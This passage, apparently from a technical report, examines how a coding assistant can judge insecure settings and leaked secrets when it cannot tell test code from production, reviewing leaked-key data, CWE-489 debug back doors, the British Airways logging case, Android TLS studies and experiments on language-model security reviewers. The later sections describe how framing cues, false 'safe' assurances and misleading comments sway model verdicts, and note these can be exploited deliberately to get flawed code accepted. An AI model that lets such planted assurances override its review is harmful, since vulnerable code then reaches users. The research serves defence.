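| Data storage | 4% | 32% |
| Cloud services | 47% | 60% |

Secrets seem more likely to work nearer to production, which gives some support for treating those in test files as less serious. But the GitLab column covers all kinds of code, and nearly half of the cloud credentials in it worked. GitGuardian also observes that developers too often use real credentials in prototypes, which seems to conflict with its advice to skip test folders.

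A better argument for reporting these keys, which doesn't depend on percentages, is that an attacker who can read the file can use the key from anywhere. The build rule that keeps a Go test's disabled certificate check out of the payment service doesn't protect an exposed key. A working payment key in `client_test.go` is therefore about as dangerous as the same key in `client.go`. The test path should lower the assistant's confidence that the key is real, but not its estimate of the harm if it is.

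The argument against reporting test passwords is that most of them are junk. In Fluid Attacks' own example, the rule flags the password `secretPassword123` in a test that logs in to `localhost`. That password matters only if someone has used it elsewhere. A sensible compromise is to ignore obvious placeholders and passwords for throwaway local servers, but report anything that is in a real provider's format or goes to an outside address. For cases in between, SonarSource's *RSPEC 2068* lists useful questions, such as whether the credential opens a sensitive database or service and whether anyone uses it in production.

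Some test files need realistic secrets. Dart's developers have a tool that detects leaked keys, and the tests for this programming language's tool contain keys that used to be genuine. According to a comment in the repository's list of exceptions, all of them have been revoked. The team can confirm this, but an assistant can't by reading. If a test would work with any password, the team can generate one while setting up the test environment, as suggested in the documentation of Eclipse openDuT, an open-source testing project, so that the repository contains no secret.

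### When the data stays ambiguous

If the assistant still can't tell, it should handle the data as real without claiming that it is. Careful handling does almost no harm if the data turns out to be invented. Confidently telling the developer that she has leaked customers' details is harmful if it is wrong, and she may not believe the assistant's next warning.

Above all, the assistant shouldn't repeat the data in its reply. A chat transcript, a build log or a comment on a pull request may reach people who can't open the original file, and it may outlast the file by years. The file name, line number and column names are enough for the developer to find the record. For a key, the assistant can add the name of the service and perhaps the first few characters, but it shouldn't show any part of a short password. When Demir and colleagues emailed website owners to warn them, they included only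 part of each key in case the wrong person opened the email.

When the assistant edits the code, it shouldn't copy the suspicious record into a new test or paste the key into a command. It can write replacement fixtures with reserved values and have the program read the key from an environment variable. Git keeps earlier versions of the file, so the owner of a possibly real key still has to revoke it after the assistant deletes it from the code. Owners often leave exposed keys active. In January 2026, GitGuardian retested keys that it had found working in public code in 2022, and more than 64% still worked.

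## How often does test or demonstration code reach production?

There is no reliable overall rate, but test and demonstration code reaches production often enough that an assistant can't rule it out. Researchers have repeatedly found disabled certificate checks in released apps, and a major airline ran a testing feature on its live systems for more than two years. These findings all come from software already in use, so they don't show what share of test code reaches production.

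### How temporary code goes live

In the simplest case, a developer turns on a debug mode or turns off a check, gets the program working, and forgets to change the setting back before release, as five of the app developers in the 2013 interviews did. Code copied from a tutorial reaches production in a similar way, but the developer may never have known that it contained the setting.

A prototype goes live when real customers start to use it, even if nobody changes its code.

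A test server can become exposed in much the same way. A developer opens it to the internet so a colleague can look at it from home, then forgets to close it. If the server holds a copy of real data, as Digi's test database did, strangers may be able to read it.

An assistant can sometimes catch a forgotten setting or a copied snippet by checking what the build includes. That doesn't work when a prototype gains users or a test server becomes reachable, because neither the code nor the build changes.

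### Active debug code

MITRE's catalogue of software weaknesses includes *CWE-489*, "Active Debug Code", which covers any product released with debugging code still enabled or active. Until 2020 the entry was called "Leftover Debug Code".

In MITRE's example, a login script accepts an optional parameter called `debug` and skips the password check when it is present. An attacker who knows about the parameter can log in with this request:

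```
/authenticate_login.cgi?username=&password=&debug=1
```

Developers often add back doors for testing that they don't intend to ship. According to MITRE, these are risky because nobody considers them during design or testing. Their severity ranges from leaking details of the server's settings to giving an attacker complete control.

CIRCL's *CWE-489*, a page from Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, links the weakness to an attack pattern called "Exploit Non-Production Interfaces". In this pattern, the attacker uses a sample, demonstration, test or debug interface that someone unintentionally left enabled on a production system.

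Recent cases vary as much as MITRE's description suggests. *CWE-489*, a page in Exploit Intel's vulnerability database, lists a flaw with a CVSS score of 5.5 in Sprig, a plugin for the website publishing system Craft CMS. Sprig's Playground feature may disclose sensitive information. CVE-2026-40035, in the program Unfurl, scores 9.1 because it exposes the debugger of Werkzeug, a Python library for web applications.

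The title of the Unfurl record mentions "String Config Parsing", which suggests a familiar Python mistake. This invented example shows how it works:

```python
debug = config["debug"]   # the settings file contains: debug = False
app.run(debug=debug)      # the text "False" counts as true
```

Python treats any non-empty text as true, so a line that was meant to turn debugging off turns it on instead. An assistant that reads only the settings file would conclude that debugging is off in production.

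The number of CWE-489 records is a poor guide to how common the problem is. Exploit Intel lists 75 vulnerabilities under CWE-489, while another database, GCVE, lists 141 on its *CWE-489* page. Many cases probably have a different label. For example, if a developer adds `verify=False` for debugging and releases it, the flaw fits both CWE-489, which describes how it got there, and CWE-295 (improper certificate validation), which describes what it does. If an analyst records only CWE-295, the case is missing from both counts.

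### British Airways

In October 2020 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, fined British Airways £20 million over a 2018 attack. According to the ICO's *Penalty Notice* (2020), the attacker got in with login details that the airline had issued to a cargo contractor's employee, then moved through the network. On 26 July the attacker reached log files containing payment card details in plain text.

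The logs came from a testing feature that the airline had intended to run only while its systems were not live, but left on after launch. When the attacker found the logs, the feature had been recording card details for about two years and seven months, since December 2015. Most of the records included the CVV, the card's security code. The airline had no business need for any of this data and attributed the mistake to human error.

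The airline kept the logs for only 95 days, but the attacker could still potentially read the details of about 108,000 cards. If the airline logged cards at a steady rate, the feature had recorded roughly ten times that number by then, and the attacker couldn't read the rest only because the airline had deleted the older logs.

The ICO also gives a larger figure of 429,612 people, but this covers the whole attack, including customers whose card details the attacker stole by altering the airline's website, which was a separate problem. The fine also covers the whole incident, so neither figure measures the harm from the testing feature alone.

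The airline reviewed some code by hand before moving it into production. The ICO found that these reviews were enough to show that the code worked, but fell short of industry standards for checking what it logged. Extra logging doesn't stop a customer from booking a flight, so a reviewer who checks only whether bookings work is unlikely to notice it.

The shop could make the same mistake with two lines like these:

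```python
if settings.LOG_PAYMENTS:  # testing only
    log.info("card: %s", card_number)
```

The comment can't show whether `LOG_PAYMENTS` is on in the live system. An assistant can look for the live value, but it's better to log only the last four digits, so that the feature does much less harm if somebody forgets to turn it off.

### Disabled checks in released software

Disabled certificate checks also reach released software. *Finding Insecure TrustManagers and Disabled Hostname Verification with CodeQL* reports five such vulnerabilities in Java programs: CVE-2020-13955, CVE-2020-17514, CVE-2020-26234, CVE-2021-21385 and CVE-2021-32700.

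One of the patterns he searched for was the verifier that accepts every host name. The other was an insecure trust manager, the Java object that decides whether to accept a certificate:

```java
public void checkServerTrusted(X509Certificate[] chain, String authType) {
    // empty, so every certificate passes
}
```

A trust manager rejects a certificate by throwing a `CertificateException`. The CodeQL query looks for trust managers that never throw this exception, directly or through another method, and reports those that a program uses to set up TLS connections.

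The researcher writes that when developers accept bad certificates, it is usually for testing, but it can also be a mistake or an oversight. He doesn't explain in his post how the code got into each of the five programs or how many programs he searched. The five CVEs therefore show that the flaw reaches released software, but not how often.

Studies of Android apps give better numbers, because researchers can download thousands of apps and examine what customers receive. In 2012, Fahl and colleagues scanned 13,500 popular free apps from Google Play with MalloDroid, a static analyser they built. According to Computerwoche, they found 1,074 apps with a problem, which is 8% of the total and 17% of those that contained https addresses. They also examined 100 apps by hand and found 41 open to man-in-the-middle attacks. The vulnerable apps had a combined install base of 39.5 to 185 million.

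A static analyser can count code that never runs. Jon Oberheide, a security researcher, made this objection in Threatpost's *Research Shows Serious Problems With Android App SSL Implementations*. He said that many developers let an app skip certificate checks in debug mode, but that the released app doesn't run that code.

### Copied snippets

In *Stack Overflow Considered Harmful?* (2017), Fischer, Böttinger and colleagues measured how insecure code spreads from Stack Overflow into Android apps. They collected the site's security-related Android snippets, labelled 1,360 by hand as secure or insecure, and used these to train a classifier. The classifier marked 1,161 of the 3,834 distinct snippets as insecure. The team then searched for matching code in 1,305,820 free Google Play apps downloaded between October 2015 and May 2016.

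"Stack Overflow Considered Harmful?" found insecure TLS snippets from Stack Overflow in 183,268 Android apps, or 14% of those it examined. Only 441 apps contained a secure TLS snippet from the site. The affected apps included finance, shopping and health apps, where users might expect more care.

Nearly all of this came from one snippet, a trust manager that skips server verification, which Fischer and colleagues found in 180,388 apps. The 14% mostly measures how widely that snippet had spread. If a popular library contained it, one author's decision could account for thousands of those apps.

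It is also uncertain how much of the code came from Stack Overflow. Of the apps with insecure TLS snippets, 182,659 matched code in a question and only 22,040 matched code in an answer. People usually ask about code they already have, so the snippets may have reached both the site and the apps from somewhere else. The study still shows that the insecure code was in the apps, but it is weaker evidence that developers copied it from the site.

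Insecure answers with a security warning had higher scores on the site than insecure answers without one, so the warnings may not have deterred readers. An assistant therefore shouldn't treat a snippet's popularity as a sign that it is safe, or assume that a developer who copied it missed the warning.

### Did Google's countermeasures work?

Google later tried to reduce these flaws with Android's network security file, which spares developers from writing their own checking code, and with Google Play checks meant to block insecure apps. In *Why Eve and Mallory Still Love Android*, Oltrogge, Huaman and colleagues (2021) tested both measures and found that neither had solved the problem.

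One study examined settings files from 1,335,322 Android apps. Among the apps with custom settings, 88.87% had weaker security than Android's defaults. Not all of these apps necessarily disabled certificate verification, because the file also controls other settings, such as whether an app may send unencrypted traffic.

The researchers then tried to publish vulnerable apps of their own and found that Google Play didn't block them effectively. In a separate static analysis of 15,000 apps, they found vulnerable certificate-checking code in 5,511, or about 37%. So an assistant shouldn't assume that someone has checked an app's TLS code just because the app is in the store.

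### Testing apps while they run

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) avoid Oberheide's objection in *Okara*, a more recent study that attacks apps while they run. They tested popular apps from Google Play and AppChina, a third-party store that serves mainland China, in the versions available in March 2025. They ran each app on an emulated phone, sent its traffic through their own server and presented it with false certificates.

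One test used a certificate from an authority the phone didn't trust, and another used a valid certificate for the wrong domain. An app counted as vulnerable if it accepted either certificate. The researchers reported a further test separately because it requires the attacker to install a certificate on the victim's phone first.

On Google Play, 3.19% of the apps were vulnerable, compared with 39.40% on AppChina. The table puts these results beside the earlier ones.

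| Apps | What the researchers counted | Share of apps |
|---|---|---|
| 13,500 from Google Play, 2012 | Code open to interception | 8% |
| 1,305,820 from Google Play, 2015–16 | Insecure TLS code that matches a Stack Overflow snippet | 14% |
| 15,000 apps, 2021 study | Vulnerable certificate-checking code | 37% |
| 17,512 from Google Play, 2025 | Acceptance of a false certificate while running | 3.19% |
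| 19,837 from AppChina, 2025 | Acceptance of a false certificate while running | 39.40% |

The rows don't form a trend because the samples and methods differ. The drop from 37% to 3.19% could reflect real improvement, but we would also expect it if much of the insecure code in apps never runs.

The 3.19% figure is probably too low, because the tool tapped the screen at random during the full scan and could miss insecure connections that start only after a login or a purchase. In an earlier trial on 69 apps known to be vulnerable, random tapping found between 58% and 74% of them, depending on the number of steps.

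Vulnerable apps tend to check some connections properly. In the median vulnerable app from Google Play, only about 8% of connections accepted a false certificate. A correct check in one file is therefore weak evidence that the rest of the program checks certificates properly.

Yang and colleagues examined 100 popular vulnerable apps by hand and found that insecure connections exposed login or registration traffic in 39, program code or updates in 27, and financial transactions in 13. An attacker who can replace an update may be able to run their own code on the phone.

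The researchers traced 41% of the vulnerabilities to third-party libraries. So an app developer may ship a disabled check that she didn't write or copy, and an assistant that searches only the app's own source won't find it.

These flaws can last for years. For another 100 vulnerable apps, the researchers collected versions from the previous five years, one every three months where possible. The median app was vulnerable for 1,384 days, and only 13% were ever fixed. The sample probably overstates how long a typical flaw lasts, because it includes only apps already known to be vulnerable, and flaws fixed within a week are easy to miss. Even so, the results give little reason to expect that someone will notice a temporary setting soon after launch.

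### Prototypes built with AI

Coding assistants have probably made it easier for a prototype to go live. Someone who can't program can describe an app and send customers a link to it the same day, without a colleague checking who can read the database.

Vulnerability records give little indication of how often this exposes data. CVE numbers mostly go to software that other people install or build on, so a prototype that its maker hosts for a few hundred customers usually won't get one. The records also rarely show whether a person or a model wrote the code. The 2025 and 2026 entries in Exploit Intel's list include firmware, a digital photo frame and an SAP business portal, and nothing in their titles suggests that an AI tool built any of them. Comparing the number of CWE-489 records before and after AI coding tools became common therefore wouldn't show what the tools had changed.

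An assistant that helps build a prototype may still be involved when it goes live, which is an advantage over anyone who studies the code later. If the user asks it to publish the app, connect a real payment account or add a sign-up page, the code is moving into production. The assistant should then recheck every setting it had accepted on the grounds that the code was only a trial.

### Why these figures don't give a base rate

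An assistant that finds `verify=False` in an unlabelled file would benefit from knowing how often such files are live. The Android studies don't measure this because they start with released apps. The 3.19% result is the share of those apps that accepted a false certificate. To measure how often test code ships, researchers would have to start with tests and prototypes that disable certificate checks and track how many go live.

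To apply Bayes' rule, the assistant would need to know how common the setting is in both live programs and other code. Suppose 3% of live programs have it.

| Share of tests and prototypes with the setting (stipulated) | Likelihood ratio | Effect of finding the setting |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1 | None |
| 15% | 1/5 | The odds of production fall to a fifth |
| 30% | 1/10 | The odds of production fall to a tenth |

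The Android studies give a rough idea of what share of live phone apps disable the check, but none of them measured the share among tests and prototypes. That share is probably higher, since developers so often disable the check for testing. Finding the setting should therefore make it somewhat less likely that the code is in production, though the assistant can't say by how much.

Even among live programs, the share depends heavily on where researchers look. In the same scan, it was twelve times higher on AppChina than on Google Play. A company's internal Python services could have a lower or higher share than either.

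Despite their limits, the figures show that thousands of developers have released code with such an obvious flaw, so the flaw's obviousness does not prove that the code is a test. Yang and colleagues also found almost no correlation between an app's popularity and whether it was vulnerable, so an assistant can't assume that a program with many users has had its certificate checks tested.

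## Do language models use context correctly when they judge security?

In most experiments so far, giving language models extra context has changed how much code they flag but has done little to help them identify which code is flawed.

### Telling code apart or flagging more of it

Context can help a model flag more of the dangerous code and less of the harmless code. It can also make the model more likely, or less likely, to flag both.

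To tell these effects apart, researchers have to test a model on both dangerous and harmless code. A hit is a dangerous piece of code that the model flags, and a false alarm is a harmless one. Suppose a model reviews 100 of each, with these invented results:

| Effect of the context | Hits | False alarms | Hits minus false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| No context | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| Better discrimination | 80 | 20 | 60 |
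| Readier to flag | 80 | 60 | 20 |
| Slower to flag | 40 | 20 | 20 |

In a study that used only dangerous code, hits would rise from 60 to 80, but researchers couldn't tell whether the model had become better at distinguishing dangerous code from safe code or was just flagging more code overall. If it was just flagging more, the developer would also get 20 extra false alarms.

### The same function with a different description

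Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, kept the code fixed and changed only the text around it. They used 435 vulnerable C and C++ functions from PrimeVul, a collection of real vulnerabilities, each paired with a harmless counterpart. They also used 970 vulnerable Python functions and 1,242 vulnerable Java functions from another collection. These had no harmless counterparts, so the researchers could measure only how often models detected the vulnerabilities.

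Eight models judged each function after a neutral request, and again with each of these cues:

| Cue | Reassuring version | Alarming version |
|---|---|---|
| Author's expertise | A principal security engineer who used to work at Google's Project Zero, a vulnerability research team | A newly hired junior developer |
| Author's record | A long-time contributor known for efficient code | A first-time contributor whose earlier work was rejected as inefficient |
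| Consequences | Recognising safe code prevents delays | Missing vulnerable code can lead to a breach |
| Task | Verify that the code follows security guidelines | Identify possible violations of the guidelines |
| Earlier verdict | An automated analysis marked the code SAFE | An automated analysis marked it VULNERABLE |
| Earlier checks | The code passed its security checks | The code did not pass |

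The next table gives the shifts for the C and C++ functions in percentage points. Each shift is the hit rate with the alarming cue minus the hit rate with the reassuring one, so a negative number means the model found more flaws with the reassuring cue. An asterisk marks a shift that was not statistically significant.

| Model | Expertise | Record | Consequences | Task | Verdict | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
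| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 13 | 21 | 36 | 15 | 9 | 10 |
| LLaMA 3.3 | 18 | 46 | 35 | 30 | 41 | 20 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 17 | 17 | 20 | 22 | 25 | 17 |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 22 | 11 | 26 | 30 | 28 | 10 |
| Mistral Small 3 | 24 | 26 | 30 | 26 | −9 | 22 |
| GPT 5.2 | −4 | 1* | 21 | 11 | −9 | 0* |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −1* | 0* | 14 | 17 | 28 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4 | 0* | 20 | 6 | 4 | 8 |

Shahriar and colleagues also expressed the shifts as a share of each model's normal hit rate and averaged them over the three languages. The two framing cues (consequences and task) had the largest effect, at 33.2%, followed by earlier results at 23.5% and the author cues at 18.4%.

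Every model found fewer flaws under the reassuring framing. With the consequences cue, the reassuring remark about delays lowered the hit rate by 25 points on average compared with the neutral request, while the warning about a breach hardly changed it. A developer could easily lower the hit rate by accident, for example by writing that she releases in an hour and can't have any false alarms. With the task cue, asking for violations had the larger effect, raising the hit rate by 16 points, while asking for verification lowered it by 4.

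A model can respond to the cue even when its overall shift is near zero. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 12 vulnerable functions only when the author was the junior developer and 15 others only when it was the security engineer, so the changes nearly cancelled out in the total.

### More hits, more false alarms

For the earlier verdict, the harmless counterparts show what the extra hits cost:

| Model | Earlier verdict | Hits | False alarms | Difference in points |
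|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 | None | 52.2% | 49.4% | 2.8 |
| LLaMA 3.3 | SAFE | 28.3% | 23.0% | 5.3 |
| LLaMA 3.3 | VULNERABLE | 69.2% | 67.6% | 1.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | None | 73.1% | 63.5% | 9.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | SAFE | 61.2% | 51.3% | 9.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | VULNERABLE | 89.2% | 83.7% | 5.5 |

The verdict changed the hit and false-alarm rates a lot, but the models remained about as bad at telling the functions apart. Shahriar and colleagues compare the effect to a volume knob. Over all 48 combinations of model and cue, each extra point of hits came with 0.994 extra points of false alarms.

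Some of the extra detections were also right for the wrong reason. When told that a security engineer had written the code, GPT 5.2 flagged nine vulnerable functions that it had previously called safe. It identified the real flaw in only two and was partly right about two more.

This result has limited generality, though. Both functions in a pair got the same cue, so the cue gave no information about which one was flawed. It could have improved discrimination only by making the model read more carefully. The experiment didn't test context that may carry real information about the code, such as a file path or a deployment record. The models also discriminated poorly even with the neutral request, so a cue couldn't have made them much worse. With that request, LLaMA 4 flagged 91.3% of the vulnerable functions and 90.8% of the harmless ones.

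The author cues shifted verdicts about twice as much for flaws that take reasoning to find, such as a division by zero, as for flaws with a recognisable pattern. `verify=False` is a recognisable pattern, so a cue may have little effect on whether a model notices it. Judging how severe the setting is takes more reasoning, so a cue may affect that judgement more.

### Telling a model that the code is safe

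*When AI Agrees Too Much* (Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of framing on whole files, with a median length of 707 lines. Six models each received 247 vulnerable files and 250 fixed ones under five framings, for a total of 14,910 queries. One framing was neutral, and the other four suggested, weakly or strongly, that the file had a bug or that it had none.

The strong claim that a file was free of a particular type of flaw had by far the largest effect. The table lists hits before false alarms.

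| Model | Neutral | Told there is no such flaw | Change in the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 97.2% / 96.8% | 3.6% / 2.0% | 0.4 to 1.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 95.5% / 92.8% | 79.4% / 66.4% | 2.7 to 13.0 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.8% / 95.2% | 53.8% / 49.2% | 1.6 to 4.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.4% / 68.4% | 8.5% / 5.2% | 0.0 to 3.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97.4% / 95.7% | 75.5% / 54.9% | 1.7 to 20.6 |
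| Claude Opus 4.5 | 95.7% / 88.0% | 88.8% / 71.2% | 7.7 to 17.6 |

GPT-4o-mini went from flagging nearly every file to flagging almost none, which is close to a change only in how readily it flags files. Claude Sonnet 4.5's results are harder to explain that way, because its false alarms fell much more than its correct detections.

The claim may have helped Sonnet tell vulnerable files from safe ones, since it named the type of flaw to look for. But Sonnet had flagged nearly everything under the neutral framing, which would have hidden any ability to tell them apart. The claim may only have revealed that existing ability by making Sonnet more reluctant to flag files. Either way, Sonnet then missed far more of the vulnerable files, about a quarter instead of fewer than 3%.

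These rates are approximate. A fixed file can contain another real defect, so some of the false alarms may be justified. Under the neutral framing, between 46% and 71% of each model's hits came with an incorrect reason, usually an issue unrelated to the known vulnerability.

People who want a flawed change accepted can also exploit such shifts on purpose, as both studies demonstrate.

### Models trust assurances and check alarms

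A "SAFE" verdict comes without reasons, so a model has nothing specific to check. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) tested claims that a model could check against the code it was given. They drew 916 pairs of vulnerable and fixed functions from PrimeVul and ran 16,572 audits with 11 model configurations.

Liu and Gao wrote a static analyser that produces notes about each function, such as which conditions hold before the program reads from an array. They then falsified some of the notes. In false assurances, they wrote that a vulnerable function had the check it was missing. For example, one note said that line 12 made sure an index wasn't negative, when line 12 only returned an error code. They also wrote false alarms, in which a fixed function was said to lack a check it had. They gave the models true notes about the same operations for comparison.

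| Notes shown to deepseek-chat | Correct on vulnerable functions | Correct on fixed functions |
|---|---|---|
| True | 75% | 67% |
| False assurance | 64% | not tested |
| False alarm | not tested | 79% |

The false assurances made the model miss real flaws, but the false alarms made it more accurate, apparently because it searched for the supposedly missing check and found it. It disputed 80% of the false alarms in its answers but only 28% of the false assurances.

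When Liu and Gao asked deepseek-chat in a separate step to check each claim, it refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms. So it could mostly check the assurances but usually didn't. That doesn't fully explain the difference, because the model was less likely to refute all the false claims about a function when they were assurances. Assurances may also be harder to refute, since the model has to establish that something is absent.

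Liu and Gao then wrote down a prediction and tested it on seven new models. False assurances moved these models' verdicts 11 points towards "safe" on average, while false alarms moved them 6 points away from "vulnerable". Four of the seven found significantly fewer real flaws after a false assurance, with drops of 13 to 19 points. False alarms didn't significantly lower accuracy in any of the 11 configurations.

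This qualifies the result that claims shift how readily a model flags code. If that were their only effect, models should follow alarms and assurances about equally. Liu and Gao conclude that when a model can check a claim against the code, whether it does so depends partly on whether the claim is an alarm or an assurance. The pattern isn't universal, since qwen-plus disputed false assurances more often than false alarms. On a later set of functions, however, false assurances misled it too.

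An assistant should therefore be most careful with claims that a flaw is harmless, such as "the proxy verifies the certificate" or "this only runs in tests". These are the claims a model is most likely to accept without opening the proxy's configuration or looking for callers. They may still be true, and a developer who suppresses a warning in good faith often has a reason.

### Making the check a separate step

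Telling a model to be sceptical doesn't reliably help. When Liu and Gao reworded the assurances as claims to verify, deepseek-chat's accuracy under false assurances rose from 64% to 82% on the functions they had used to choose the wording. On other functions, it rose only from 38% to 45%, which was not significant.

It worked better to check the claims in a separate step, where one call to the model compared each claim with the code. The audit then received the confirmed claims and a list of the refuted ones. In a test on 300 new pairs, this raised deepseek-chat's accuracy under false assurances from 54% to 66% and did not lower it when the notes were true. For qwen-plus, the gain was half as large and not significant.

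Showing the models all of the true notes raised accuracy by only about 2 points, which could be chance. What the notes described was already visible in the code.

Context helped much more in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (2026), where the language model didn't make the final decision. In the paper's system, EVIDENT, a model finds the relevant code and writes a harness, a small program that sets up the conditions for a closer analysis. A static analyser, Frama-C/Eva, then decides whether the reported error is possible.

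EVIDENT was tested on 200 warnings about Android kernel drivers, of which 40 were confirmed bugs and 160 were false alarms. Depending on the model, it removed 78 to 102 of the false alarms and kept all 40 bugs. When the models made the final decision themselves, every model missed confirmed bugs. EVIDENT handles errors that an analyser can rule out by examining the program. Examining the program can't show whether a company has deployed a service, so that still requires outside evidence such as a deployment record.

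### Why misleading comments had no effect in one experiment

*Can Adversarial Code Comments Fool AI Security Reviewers* (Thornton, 2026) tested whether misleading code comments change models' verdicts. According to Liu and Gao, it found no significant effect on frontier models in a benchmark of 100 samples.

The size of the benchmark explains part of the difference from the other studies. Under the exact test that Liu and Gao use for paired verdicts, even if all the changes go in the same direction, at least six of a model's 100 verdicts must change for the shift to be significant. An experiment of this size can easily miss a shift of 3 or 4 points. It would be unlikely to miss the 20-point shifts that Shahriar and colleagues found with framing, so there must be other reasons for the difference.

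The effect of a cue probably depends partly on the model. In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, author cues hardly changed the results of the three commercial models but shifted those of the open models by 11 to 46 points. The effect may also depend on where the cue appears. A comment is part of the code under review, whereas a framing cue changes the request itself, which a model has good reason to follow. Framing shifted even the commercial models' results by 6 to 21 points.

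The flaws may also differ. If most of the 100 samples contained flaws with an obvious pattern, a comment would have been unlikely to hide them. Liu and Gao used functions whose missing checks are easy to overlook, and their false notes referred to particular lines.

Thornton's result is therefore reassuring about how strong models handle comments, but it doesn't extend to every kind of context. It also covers only whether a model finds a flaw. With a comment such as `# test server only`, a model could still find the flaw but give it a lower severity rating.

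### Writing code for an unknown environment

Missing context can also affect the code that models write. Ma, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Security in LLM Code Generation through Real-World Risk Scenarios*, tested this with 2,700 prompts in nine programming languages. In one of their three scenarios, the prompt leaves out the operational context, such as whether a requested file upload service is open to the public or only to trusted colleagues.

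Each of the eight models produced vulnerable code more than 56% of the time on average. The rate was highest, at 66%, when the security requirements were vague, so it was no higher than that when operational context was missing. It was 52% when the request conflicted with security, such as a request to disable certificate validation.

Ma and colleagues then gave the models a second version of each prompt. For the scenario with missing context, they added security constraints and explicit assumptions about the environment. Across all three scenarios, the new prompts lowered vulnerability rates by 37% to 45%, depending on the model. But the prompts changed the stated environment and the security advice together, so the study can't isolate the effect of knowing where the code will run.

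*Safe by Accident* (2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of the environment. It tested whether database code written by models leaves data in a safe state after a crash. Some of the code was safe only in one database mode and unsafe in autocommit mode, where the database saves each change immediately instead of saving a group of changes together.

One sentence about the mode lowered the share of unsafe code by 30 percentage points for the four models that the researchers reached through an API, about as much as an explicit request for crash safety did. The code models that they ran locally didn't act on the sentence. Gemma 4, one of the API models, wrote unsafe code 51% of the time with only the request for safety, 28% with only the sentence about the mode, and 2% with both.

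So some models can use a plain fact about the environment when they write code. But the word "production" is much vaguer than the database mode, which has a direct technical consequence. A model has to infer from "production" that the data is real, strangers can reach the service and outages are unacceptable.

### Does a model's confidence match the security of its code?

An assistant that can't tell whether a flaw matters could still report how sure it is. That helps only if the assistant is well calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the statements it makes with 80% confidence are true.

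*An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (Siddiq, Rahman and Santos, 2026) tested the calibration of three models. Each model wrote 12,000 answers to 100 Python tasks and estimated the probability that each answer was secure. The researchers then ran the code against functional tests and attacks. They also tried 125 tasks in which the model had to repair a known vulnerability in a real repository.

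They measured calibration error by sorting the answers into ten bands of confidence. For each band, they took the gap between the average confidence and the share of secure answers, then averaged the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more answers. If a model's confidence is always 100% but only 20% of its answers are secure, its error is 0.8. They also counted the insecure answers given with at least 80% confidence.

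| Model | Secure answers, Python tasks | Calibration error, Python tasks | Confident but insecure, Python tasks | Confident but insecure, repositories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 12–15% | 0.46 | 34% | 83% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 16–17% | 0.25 | 18% | 70% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 5–7% | 0.41 | 38% | 74% |

The figures for the Python tasks come from the study's main calibration results. The study's comparison with repositories uses lower figures for these tasks, between 9% and 17% confident but insecure. With either set of figures, the models did far worse in repositories. This is a problem for an assistant, because developers need its estimates most in real projects.

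The researchers' definition of "secure" somewhat exaggerates the overconfidence. They asked each model to assume that its code worked and to rate only its security, but then counted any code that failed the functional tests as insecure. Calibration on the Python tasks improved when they looked only at working code. Two of the models are also old, and newer ones may do better.

The study concerns models' confidence in code they wrote themselves. Reviewing a developer's `verify=False` is a different task, and a model may be well calibrated about whether certificate verification is off but poorly calibrated about whether the code is live. Until someone measures this, an assistant shouldn't downgrade or drop a warning just because it estimates a 90% chance that the code is a test.

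### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to have changed only the stated environment or file path, from test to production, and measured the severity a model assigns. *On Predicting Vulnerability Severity Using In-Context Learning* (2026) comes close. It asked models for severity scores, but it varied the examples and the description of the flaw rather than where the code runs. A review, *LLMs for Software Vulnerability Prediction and Prioritization* (2026), reports that context signals improve the ranking of vulnerabilities compared with ordering them by CVSS score alone, but this doesn't show how a model responds when one fact about the environment changes.

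A suitable experiment would give models the same code under three conditions: described as a unit test that sends invented orders to a local server, described as a production service with real customers, and with no description. A separate test would change only the path, for example from `tests/client.py` to `payments/client.py`. The models would rate severity from 0 to 10 and, separately, give their confidence. Human reviewers with all the facts would set the correct scores.

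The code should include control cases whose severity doesn't depend on the environment. Without them, a model that simply gave higher severity ratings in response to the word "production" would appear to understand the risk.

| Code | Correct change from test to production | Change if the model only becomes more alarmed |
|---|---|---|
| A request with `verify=False` | Severity rises from none to high | Severity rises |
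| The same request with verification on | None | Severity rises |
| A working payment key in the source | None, because severity is high in both | Severity rises |

The key also tests for the opposite mistake, since a model may wrongly rate it as minor in a test.

Some cases should use file paths that conflict with the build rule. For example, Go can include `test/client.go` in the live program, but not `client_test.go`. If a model gives both files the same low severity, it is relying on the word "test" rather than on what Go builds. The researchers should also settle their prompts and predictions in advance and test them on code they haven't used before, since Liu and Gao's best prompt wording lost most of its effect on new functions.

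## What errors follow from assuming production, and from assuming a test?

An assistant that can't find out where code runs still has to decide how to respond to `verify=False`. It assumes production if it warns as though customers depended on the code, and it assumes a test if it says nothing because the file looks like one. It can also assume that every insecure setting is deliberate, or that every one is a mistake. These four assumptions are defaults, which the assistant uses in place of evidence it doesn't have.

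### Four defaults and their errors

| Default | Typical false alarm | Typical miss | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production | An urgent warning about a unit test that sends invented orders to a server on the same laptop | A real flaw that the developer skips because the last twenty warnings were about tests | The developer, then the customers behind the warning she skipped |
| Test | A complaint about real customer data in a "test" that is actually the live service | The payment service's call to `test.NewClient()` | Customers |
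| Deliberate | A request for a written exception for a line someone pasted into a throwaway script | A forgotten debugging setting in the payment client, which passes for a decision | Customers, and a developer who would gladly have fixed it |
| Mistake | A report that a Go client with a sound `VerifyConnection` function accepts any server | The certificate problem that made someone turn the check off | The developer, and customers if the connection breaks |

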